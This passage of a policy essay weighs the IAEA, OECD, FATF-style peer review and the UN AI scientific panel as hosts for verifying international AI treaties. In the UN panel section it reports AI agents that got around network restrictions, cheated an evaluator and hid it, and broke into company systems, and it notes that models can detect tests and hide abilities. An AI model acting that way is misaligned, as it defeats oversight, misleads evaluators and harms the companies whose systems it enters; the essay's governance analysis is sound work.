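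missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The measured amount of nuclear material rarely matches the records exactly, because powder sticks to pipes and instruments have small errors. So analysts must judge whether a gap is too large to have an innocent explanation.

At a data center, the boundary could be one building. Krawec's counterpart to the listing is a hardware inventory report, in which the AI developer or the data center's operator would list every chip, server, memory unit, storage device, piece of networking equipment and cooling system. The verification body would keep the report secret, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Suppose a building had 100,000 AI chips in January, received 20,000 during the year and shipped out 5,000. It should have 115,000 in December. If inspectors count only 114,000, the operator has to explain the missing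 1,000.

Accounting for chips should be easier than accounting for material at a nuclear plant. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, so an honest operator's count should balance exactly, as long as someone records the broken ones.

Verifying how chips are used is much harder than accounting for the chips themselves. Inspectors who can account for all of a country's highly enriched uranium can be fairly confident that none has gone into a bomb, but finding every chip in its place doesn't show them what the chips have been computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore apply the accounting to chip use as well. The verifying party would try to confirm that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of AI compute. In the example, 114,000 chips provide about 82 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If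 the operator could explain only 72 million of them, the missing 10 million would equal nearly 14,000 chips running all month, more than enough for a large training run.

Somebody would still have to check that the explanations were true. Harack and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-evident records and a trusted data center for this purpose, and the IAEA has nothing similar to provide.

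Krawec rates the hardware inventory report's feasibility as low for now, because it needs an authority that can compel companies to submit one. This is the tool that most needs experienced inspectors, but it can't be used until there is a treaty. Researchers could build the open-source database next year without the IAEA's help.

But inspectors could teach inspection skills before then. They know how to draw a boundary without gaps that a host could exploit, seal a room, compare an inventory with delivery records, and decide whether a discrepancy justifies a second visit. They also know how hosts delay inspections. A government could hire a few retired inspectors to take an inventory of one of its own data centers, perhaps as part of the mock inspections that Milton wants Britain to hold. They would need to work with AI engineers because they haven't learned to recognize a disguised training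 run.

### What happened in Iran

Iran is the best test of what an inspectorate can achieve, since the IAEA has had extensive access there and has also lost it.

Around the turn of the century, Iran was running a secret nuclear program. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA's monitoring system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. But according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Iranian whistleblowers revealed the program, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. If Wasil is right, the inspectors were more useful for establishing the facts than for finding the hidden sites. An AI verification body would probably depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies in the same way.

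The IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council, sanctions followed, and negotiations eventually led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Wasil concludes that inspectors can supply facts that everyone needs, but powerful governments decide what to do about them and can change their minds. The chemical weapons inspectorate has the same weakness. It suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021, but stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia, which supported Syria, has a veto.

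In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, asked what the war meant for AI. Brundage thinks an IAEA for AI would need access and credibility. With access, it would know where the biggest data centers are and could check that chips weren't disappearing, that nobody was smuggling out model weights, and that AI systems met agreed standards. With credibility, nearly all governments would trust its staff to know their subject and report only the facts. In Brundage's view, the IAEA largely had both, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but the war still happened.

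Brundage nevertheless likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, because nearly everyone wants to stop AI from going rogue or helping people build biological weapons, and a body that checked basic precautions would reassure each country that the others were taking them. Brundage also thinks chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, since the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses. (Suppliers and nuclear powers are not really comparable, though having so few suppliers does help.)

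Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is far more pessimistic. He told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, because advanced projects may be secret, AI has huge numbers of users, and people can build it into all sorts of civilian or military systems. This is a good objection to controlling every use of AI, but it is less convincing for the biggest training runs, which need buildings full of chips.

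Brundage accepts that a good inspectorate would leave some questions unanswered, and calls this the "last mile" problem. Inspectors are good at noticing large-scale uranium enrichment but much worse at finding out whether leaders have decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran's leaders had. In AI, a verification body might track the ten largest data centers fairly easily but struggle to track the largest thousand. It might never learn that a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing down the automation of AI research.

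Time could be an even bigger problem. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it tried to build one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though others may take months. An inspector's report that has to go through a board of states and then the Security Council would come too late to stop a change that takes hours. Brundage hopes trusted AI auditors could one day do some of this work, but doesn't know for which risks that would be feasible.

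Since the bombing, the IAEA has lost most of its access. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2025 that Iran's parliament had suspended cooperation, and that Iranian officials had accused the agency of complicity in the attacks and barred Grossi from the country. By September 2026 the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. Grossi told its annual conference that they had done no on-site verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Other countries may have trusted the agency's findings, but that trust did not help once Iran stopped letting inspectors in.

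### The case for giving the IAEA a role

The first argument for involving the IAEA despite this record is that few organizations have as much practice at technical work among people who distrust each other. Unlike the safety institutes' engineers, its inspectors have worked in countries that wanted them gone. Its staff have also helped arrange ceasefires around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant so that crews could repair the power lines needed to cool its reactors.

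The agency has also long received secret information from rival governments. An AI company might accept an inventory of its hardware if it believed that competitors would never see it, and a new body would have to earn that trust. The IAEA's confidentiality rules could serve as a first draft of the new body's rules. But they protect lists of materials and facilities, and AI inspectors may need to see code and data worth billions of dollars, so the new rules would have to be stricter.

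The IAEA also has both China and the United States as members, whereas the safety institutes' network has never included China. China's atomic energy authority hosted the IAEA's fusion conference in Chengdu in October 2025, and the US energy secretary spoke at the agency's annual conference in September 2026. An AI unit at the IAEA could start with both countries involved.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. China and the United States are two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Unlike the treaty's other members, these five don't have to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The agency's experience with difficult inspections comes mostly from states like Iran. An AI treaty would need equally demanding inspections in Texas and Inner Mongolia, and the IAEA has never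 had the right to conduct such inspections there.

Its legal position may also help. The IAEA works closely with the UN but is not formally part of it, and it has its own statute, members and budget. Its members could therefore approve a small AI project without asking the General Assembly. That might appeal to governments that regard the UN as ineffective. Grossi's chief of cabinet likes to tell visitors that the agency is "not a talking shop". The IAEA may also be more likely than most international bodies to get American support. Di Sario reports that some people think it was spared the sharp cuts other organizations have suffered because of Trump's enthusiasm for nuclear energy and Grossi's contacts in Trump's circle.

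### The case against

The most obvious obstacle is the agency's statute. The passage Belfield quotes tasks the agency with spreading the benefits of atomic energy around the world. Its authority covers nuclear materials, equipment and facilities, according to Old Dominion University's *IAEA Safeguards*. A data center is none of these, even if a nearby reactor powers it. To amend the statute, two-thirds of the states voting at the agency's conference must approve the change, and then two-thirds of all members, now 120 states, must ratify it. An amendment to enlarge the agency's board, adopted in 1999, still lacked enough ratifications 25 years later.

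Governments could partly get around this by signing a separate agreement and asking the IAEA to lend an AI unit offices and administrative help, though any member that disliked the arrangement could argue that the statute forbids it. They could also hire former inspectors without changing the statute. The statute is therefore a serious obstacle to making the IAEA the verification body, but only a minor one to having its people train others.

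The agency also knows little about AI. For its 2025 workshop it brought in 30 outside experts, who recommended that it teach its staff "AI literacy" and start with small projects. The workshop report also mentions limits on the agency's computing equipment and other resources. Expertise in using AI to sort documents would not be much help in investigating a training run. For a course or a mock inspection, the IAEA could borrow engineers from the safety institutes, which lack the inspectors that it has. The option of borrowing engineers is a weaker argument for putting the permanent staff in Vienna, because they would mostly be new people doing a job that the agency doesn't understand.

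The IAEA can also buy less each year because its budget has stayed flat while prices have risen, according to staff who spoke to Di Sario. Grossi's chief of cabinet complained that member states expect inspectors to fly ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear facility. If more countries build reactors, the agency will have more sites to visit. Governments that wanted AI work could pay for it separately, as Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain did when they supported the 2025 workshop. But each experienced inspector who moved to AI would leave a gap in the nuclear work that money couldn't quickly fill.

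The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a dispute over AI could damage nuclear inspections. If an IAEA unit accused a government of hiding a data center, the government might retaliate by expelling the agency's nuclear inspectors or refusing to pay its share of the budget. A nuclear dispute could also obstruct AI verification, since a country in Iran's position would be unlikely to welcome the same organization into its data centers. Governments could try to keep these disputes separate by giving the AI unit its own staff, director and governing board. But the more they separated the unit from the IAEA, the less it would gain from belonging to the agency, and an angry government might ignore the separation anyway. The unit would get offices, a payroll and some good advice from the IAEA, but these benefits are small compared with the harm that weaker nuclear inspections could do.

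Governments could get most of that advice without making the IAEA responsible for AI. They could pay for training courses, borrow inspectors, and adapt the agency's published procedures. Krawec, who knows the agency's tools in more detail than most people who write about AI, recommends an international research program on verification that would study how to measure compute, audit models' behavior, and report the results. Krawec suggests the Global Partnership on AI, which belongs to the OECD, as a possible host rather than the IAEA.

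## The OECD

The OECD, which hosts the partnership that Krawec has in mind, collects a lot of information about AI but checks very little of it. It has 38 member countries, including the United States but not China, and mostly produces standards, statistics and comparisons of government performance. Two of its less familiar activities come closer to verification. It staffs a body whose members review each other's defenses against money laundering, and in 1957 its predecessor drew up a treaty that allowed it to send inspectors into nuclear plants.

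### Company reports

In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The next year it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting questionnaire, which opened in February 2025 and is based on the code's 11 actions. Organizations explain how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes their answers under their names.

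By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in a first round and 35 in a second, which used a simpler version of the questionnaire launched in May. Nearly half of the 35 came from organizations that had already reported once. French organizations sent ten, Japanese ones eight and American ones seven. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school took part in both rounds, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, joined in the second. No Chinese organization has reported, and neither Meta nor xAI appears by name. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations had promised to use the new version, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but neither of those two had done so by 19 November.

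The OECD states that it does not review or verify the answers, and that taking part does not certify that an organization complies with the code. It also tells organizations to leave out confidential information, which would cover much of what an inspector would want to know, such as where a company keeps its chips and what it used them for last month. OECD staff analyze the reports as a group. From the first round, they concluded that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. That may well be true, but the conclusion is based on what the companies chose to write.

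The questionnaire could be more useful than this suggests, because several leading developers already answer its questions in the same format. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. If the OECD added a question about compute, as Krawec would like, an inspectorate could later compare the answers with chip sales and electricity use.

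### Incidents and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents, which it defines as events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The monitor draws on media reports, so it depends on journalists to find them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. A secret training run would not appear in this data unless it leaked or went badly wrong.

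The OECD wants governments themselves to collect better reports of AI incidents. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers them a shared form with 29 criteria, which they can adapt to their own laws. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that this work could grow into an international incident response center. The center would pass alerts between governments and AI companies, and companies that reported in good faith would not face legal or commercial penalties, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

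Protecting companies from penalties is a sensible way to learn about accidents, since they would otherwise keep quiet. Such protection would be a strange rule for a verification body, which has to act when somebody breaks a treaty. But handling urgent, confidential reports from competing companies would give the center's staff experience they can't get from published questionnaires.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 with 15 members and merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. According to the OECD, GPAI has had 46 member countries since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. India, Brazil and Singapore belong to GPAI but not to the OECD. In *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the OECD promises all GPAI members an equal footing. China is not a member of GPAI.

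The work plan that ministers discussed that February included tracking AI policies, improving the Hiroshima questionnaire, studying AI agents and examining AI in agriculture (GPAI, 2026). It also included live data on AI compute capacity, which is the item closest to verification. If a country declared 200,000 AI chips and the OECD's statisticians had good reason to expect 300,000, inspectors would know to ask about the difference. The plan does not include any inspections, so the inspectors would still have to find the other 100,000 chips themselves.

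### How governments grade each other on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) goes much further than any of the OECD's AI work. The G7 founded it in Paris in 1989 to set standards against money laundering and, later, the financing of terrorism. The OECD provides its secretariat, but the FATF is independent. Together with its regional partners, it oversees more than 200 countries and territories, according to AML Intelligence. It uses peer review, in which officials from some countries assess another.

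FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a review that takes up to 18 months. FATF trains officials as assessors, and its president picks a team from among them without input from the country under review. The team first spends about four months rating the country's laws against 40 recommendations, on a four-level scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant" (FinIntegrity). It then visits the country to check whether the laws work in practice. FATF now treats this as the main part of the review because it has learned that countries can have good laws and not apply them. Even the United States goes through this review, with assessors meeting its officials, police and banks (FACT Coalition).

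A country passes an FATF review only if it can show the other members that its system works. It can comment on the draft report and argue with the assessors face to face, but they decide what the draft says. The report then goes to a meeting of all the members, who can overrule a rating only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote. A country that dislikes its rating therefore has to persuade every other member to change it, whereas under START I either side could block a finding by withholding its agreement. The FATF's rule is much better for a verification body if powerful states will accept it.

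FATF publishes the report about two months later. Under the current rules, countries have three years to fix the problems, and those that fail may face a public warning (FATF 2022). FATF also puts countries with serious deficiencies on a "grey list", to which it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in 2026 (AMLP Forum). FATF cannot fine anyone, but governments fear the list, mainly because it makes foreign banks and investors warier of the countries on it.

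Most governments want other countries to catch money launderers, so a country under review has little reason to fear that its assessors will exploit what they see. Assessors of an AI program, however, might come from a rival country that wants the information for itself. The procedures that FATF (2022) first published for the current round of reviews let assessors ask for documents, "redacted if necessary", but in an AI review the redacted parts might well be the ones the assessors needed.

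### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar method for AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly. The plan borrows from FATF and from the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. The aviation agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and American regulators can ban a state's airlines from the United States if they find that the state falls short of the agency's standards.

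To earn a certificate, a country might have to require licenses for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Trager and colleagues offered the 10²⁴ figure, about what a thousand H100 chips can do in a month, as an example in 2023 and expected it to change. The data centers would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training the largest models.

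Suppose Japan applied for certification. Assessors from other countries would read its licensing law and then ask the Japanese regulator for evidence that the law worked. They might ask how many training runs the regulator had licensed, how it would detect an undeclared one, and whether it had ever punished a company. If Japan failed, certified countries would stop importing products that relied on Japanese AI and stop selling Japan advanced chips.

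Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that was lenient with an offender would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would not depend on countries volunteering to confront offenders. They admit the arrangement could break down if one of the largest markets left.

This is indirect verification, because the assessors judge the regulator and the regulator deals with the companies. As an exception, Trager and colleagues would let small countries that cannot afford a capable regulator ask the organization to monitor their companies directly.

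The plan would work best against a government that means well but regulates badly. It excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, where a cheating government would probably put a forbidden project. Speed is another difficulty, because FATF reviews countries on a six-year cycle and a large training run can finish in a few months. An AI organization could review countries more often, but its assessors would still mostly examine what a regulator had done in the past.

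It is also unclear what China would gain. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because exporting countries have other reasons to restrict sales. China could therefore open its regulator to foreign assessors, pass their assessment, and still be unable to buy the chips.

### The nuclear inspectors of 1957

The OECD's experience with inspection began under its predecessor, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. In December 1957 that organisation's member governments signed the *Convention on the Establishment of a Security Control* (1957) to ensure that nobody used the joint nuclear projects they were setting up, such as shared plants, for weapons. The convention entered into force in July 1959 and has 16 parties, all of them European except Turkey.

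On paper, the inspectors had broad powers. They were to have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who worked with the controlled material. A bureau of government representatives issued a warrant for each inspection. The host government got advance notice that inspectors were coming but not which plant they would visit. Its officials could accompany the inspectors if they didn't slow them down. If a plant refused entry, the president of a special tribunal had three days to decide whether to order it to admit the inspectors. A two-thirds majority, not counting the accused government's vote, could cut off nuclear supplies or demand their return.

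Some of these rules would suit AI. Inspectors who revealed what they had seen could be prosecuted in any member country, even after leaving the job, and a company could claim compensation for exceptional damage from an inspection. AI developers would probably insist on both. The convention also let the parties to any other nuclear agreement request the same inspectors, an early version of the role delegated inspectors would have under an AI treaty.

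But the control covered only the joint projects, the material that came from them, and whatever governments chose to add. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organization, was to carry it out in its member countries on the OECD's behalf. In October 1976 the governments suspended the control regulations until further notice, and they have never revived them. The IAEA was by then inspecting under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the governments may have seen little point in keeping another inspectorate. The OECD could reuse the convention's text, but anyone who worked under it has surely retired, so the OECD would have to recruit and train inspectors from scratch.

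### Standards, secrets and China

Nobody prominent seems to have proposed the OECD as the verification body. Proposals that mention it give it smaller roles. Trager and colleagues list the OECD and the UN among the places where governments could agree on minimum standards, but they want a new organization to handle certification. Krawec would have GPAI host research, and Cormann's response center would deal with incidents.

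The OECD is well suited to work on standards. A treaty on training runs would need definitions of an AI chip, a data center and a training run that lawyers in a dozen countries could apply. Governments have already used the OECD's definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act and in American executive orders, according to Cormann. The OECD also maintains a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries, and its staff are used to getting officials to fill in the same form in the same way. Writing definitions can take years, and the work can begin without a treaty. American membership also helps, because the United States would have taken part in writing them.

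The OECD is much less suited to handling secrets. Its AI work is designed for publication, and it has no corps of AI inspectors, let alone ones with security clearances. *AI Safety Institutes*, a guest article on its website, notes that only government bodies with the authority to handle sensitive information can carry out some tests involving national security. This is one reason governments gave model testing to their own institutes. An OECD inspector would need the trust of every government whose data centers were on the list, which no single country's clearance would provide.

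China's absence is probably the decisive objection to using the OECD as it stands. GPAI says that it wants to expand "on the basis of shared values", which seems unlikely to include China. But FATF has its secretariat at the OECD and chooses its own members. FATF's *Find out about the world, a region, or a country* lists both China and the United States, so Chinese officials already take part in peer review run from Paris. Governments could set up an AI body in the same way, with the OECD supplying offices, payroll and statisticians, and the members writing the rules on inspection and secrecy.

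Chinese officials would have reasons to hesitate. China joined FATF only in 2007, 18 years after the G7 founded it, and had to accept standards that others had written. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese officials might wonder whether an AI body in Paris would suspend China in a crisis over Taiwan. China would be more likely to join if it helped write the rules from the start, including the rule on suspension.

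## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has included both Chinese and American scientists since it first met in March 2026, although the US government voted against appointing the members. The panel's 40 experts read research on AI and summarize it for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. They don't carry out inspections, but they could tell the US and Chinese governments what inspectors would be able to check, which is hard for the safety institutes or the OECD to do convincingly without China.

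### Mandate and members

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel is to write one report a year "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and it can't cover military AI. The panel may also publish thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days, open to every government.

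More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General picked 40, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States against. Their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. China and the United States have two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind the Venice proposal, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

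UN staff organize the panel's work but do not direct its science, and the UN does not review its findings. The Assembly provided no new money. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited donations, which the panel must make public.

### Verification in the preliminary report

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and plans a full one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines AI verification as "assessing whether AI systems function as intended" and calls it an open challenge. This definition is closer to evaluation than to checking compliance with a treaty. The panel does not discuss how one state could check another's compliance or include the question in its list of evidence gaps, which includes labor markets, bioweapons and the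 AI supply chain.

The panel's account of evaluation is more useful. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Assurance therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outsider checks those thresholds in a standard way.

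Testing is getting harder, too. A model may have memorized the answers during training, or score so well that the test can't distinguish it from a better model. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the panel warns that people could instruct such a model to hide dangerous abilities. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty inside a model, but for closed models this takes more access than outsiders usually get. The panel also thinks evaluators should test the whole system in use, including its tools and users. The safety institutes had left open how to do that.

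Some of the panel's figures bear on a treaty more directly, although the members present them as evidence of inequality. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A treaty between these two countries alone would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power. These figures leave out any computing power in unknown clusters.

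The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Advocates of early preparation could make the same argument about verification methods. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

### Reading about AI and inspecting it

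The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows how the panel investigates without any powers. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026, examines incidents between May and July 2026 involving AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity. The agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and wider research. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks but made no recommendations.

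This worked because both companies had disclosed a good deal. A government hiding a training run would disclose nothing, and the panel could not force it to disclose anything. The table compares the panel with an inspectorate such as the IAEA's.

| | The UN panel | An inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarize research on civilian AI for all governments | Find out whether a particular state is keeping a particular promise |
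| Access | Published work, and whatever companies or governments volunteer | The sites, records and equipment that a treaty opens to it |
| Staff | 40 experts with other jobs, helped by UN officials | Full-time inspectors, analysts and laboratory staff |
| Secrecy | Publishes its evidence so that others can check it | Protects the secrets of the states and companies it inspects |
| Right to accuse | None | Can report a state to the treaty's members |

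Secrecy may be the hardest of these differences to overcome. Scientists earn trust by showing their evidence, but inspectors often have to ask for trust without showing theirs. If a company let panel members read its training code in confidence, they couldn't cite the code in a public report, so other scientists couldn't check their conclusion.

### What the panel could do now

The resolution does not bar the panel from studying how to verify limits on civilian AI. The panel could form a working group and ask the engineers who build verification equipment for advice.

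The group could begin with definitions. A diplomat who had read only the preliminary report might think that "AI verification" meant testing chatbots. Treaty drafters would need to know what counts as a training run. If the treaty defined a run as ending when the developer released the model, a company could release it early and carry on training. The OECD has more experience writing definitions, but the panel has Chinese members who could say which ones Beijing would find unworkable.

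A published account of what inspectors can and can't check would be more valuable. For each possible treaty rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on models with certain abilities, the group could describe the available methods, how well anyone has tested them, how a cheating state might defeat them and what secrets they would expose. Harack and colleagues have already done much of this, but their study was led from Oxford. If Chinese and American panel members agreed that inspectors could count chips at declared sites but couldn't yet tell what the chips had computed, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as the other's propaganda.

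The panel could do this fairly quickly, since its brief on the OpenAI incident came out within three months of the events. But thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A bigger problem is that there isn't much research to summarize, and the panel would soon run out if Milton is right about how few engineers work on verification. It could identify missing experiments but, unlike the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban, it has no mandate to run them.

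The panel has not yet announced any work of this kind. The topics it has suggested for future briefs include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets. The suggested topic closest to verification is AI governance instruments and how well they work.

The exclusion of military AI would leave a serious gap in any account the panel wrote, as it does in Trager and colleagues' certification plan. The panel interprets the exclusion strictly and treats even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as off limits where it concerns the military. The panel could explain how to inspect a company's data center but not one on an army base, even if both used the same chips.

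### What would need a new resolution

The General Assembly could remove the military exclusion by passing a new resolution. It could also give the panel a budget, full-time staff, rules for handling secrets and authority to commission experiments. The panel's members have written that they are ready to take on new tasks from governments.

The Assembly can consider such changes to the panel's terms of reference during the session that opens in September 2027, when it is due to review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments on priorities for AI governance and feed the results into that review. Any government that cares about verification could ask the co-chairs to include it among those priorities. The panel's opponents could also use the review to weaken the panel or close it.

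The UN General Assembly can only recommend that states admit inspectors to data centers. Inspectors would need an invitation, a treaty or an order from the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

### Chinese support and American opposition

The panel's best qualification is its broad membership. It has members from all five UN regions, including scientists from Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis, while the safety institutes' network consists mostly of American allies. Many of the panel members' countries would have to rely on an AI inspectorate's findings, and some might have to admit its inspectors.

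The members can also publish without asking governments to approve the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, and Oweke writes that getting this approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. The AI panel could report that a verification method doesn't work even if a president had just promised to use it. But a Chinese scientist who agrees with a finding does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

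The panel could not serve as the verification body if the United States opposed it, because most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States, and Washington could refuse to admit inspectors. American opposition matters less for the panel's written work. The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote, about six months before it opposed the appointments. American officials can still read the panel's reports and, if they find one useful, draw on it in talks with China without crediting the UN.

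Part-time membership is a similar problem. Oweke notes that the members meet mostly online, few know UN procedure, and the Assembly left them to write their own rules. They still produced a first report in four months. But inspectors have to travel at short notice and spend weeks on a site, which people with university chairs and company jobs can't do.

An inspection role could also ruin the panel's reputation as a scientific body. Even its cautious brief on the OpenAI incident drew complaints. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery about its models, when existing ideas of corporate liability were sufficient. The reaction would be far worse if the panel accused the United States or China of breaking a treaty. Panel members from the accused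 country would have to choose between their colleagues and their government, and governments might start nominating people for their loyalty. It seems wiser to let the panel assess verification methods and have another organization use them.

Some critics already doubt the panel's independence. According to Oweke, four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* also argues that the panel depends on states, because governments appoint its members and its reports have to be ready for a political meeting.

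Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't remove them. For example, a company that might have to install monitoring hardware would like the panel to call such hardware impractical. The panel could reduce this problem by excluding people with a stake in the findings from a working group on verification, while still letting them give evidence to it.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

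On 24 November, the day after he called in Barbados for a global framework within a year, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is close to a request for the working group, although verifying a risk is different from verifying that a state has kept its commitments. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

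The response in Barbados was friendly but focused mostly on access to AI. Countries with hardly any chips understandably care more about getting some than about who will count them. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, Xinhua reported. But the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in the Global South's ability to build and use AI, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips.

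The United States has taken a different approach. The agreement that technology executives signed at a meeting with Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). By early December, neither Washington nor Beijing appeared to have offered to draft Guterres's framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Its deadline, November 2027, falls about two months after the Assembly opens the session in which it can change the panel's mandate.

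### The new organization in Shanghai

China has founded an AI organization that could also host verification work. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the organization as a push to shape governance outside the UN. Guterres still attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its reported aims are to promote cooperation and make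 AI beneficial, safe and fair, with no mention of inspections. Beijing would trust it as a verification body but Washington almost certainly would not, which is the opposite of the problem with the safety institutes' network. It might be more useful as a partner, for instance by hosting the Chinese half of joint verification trials while a safety institute hosted the other half.

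## The case for founding a new body when it is needed

All four existing institutions would need big changes before they could inspect a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia. That is an argument for founding a new verification body instead, and most people who want one would rather not wait for states to agree on a treaty. Belfield would build up to a new agency over years through the safety institutes. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for a new international agency that would start now with whichever countries are willing.

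### What past treaties did

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines who should inspect AI using a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the inspectors into states' own inspectors, inspectors from a new organization, and delegated inspectors.

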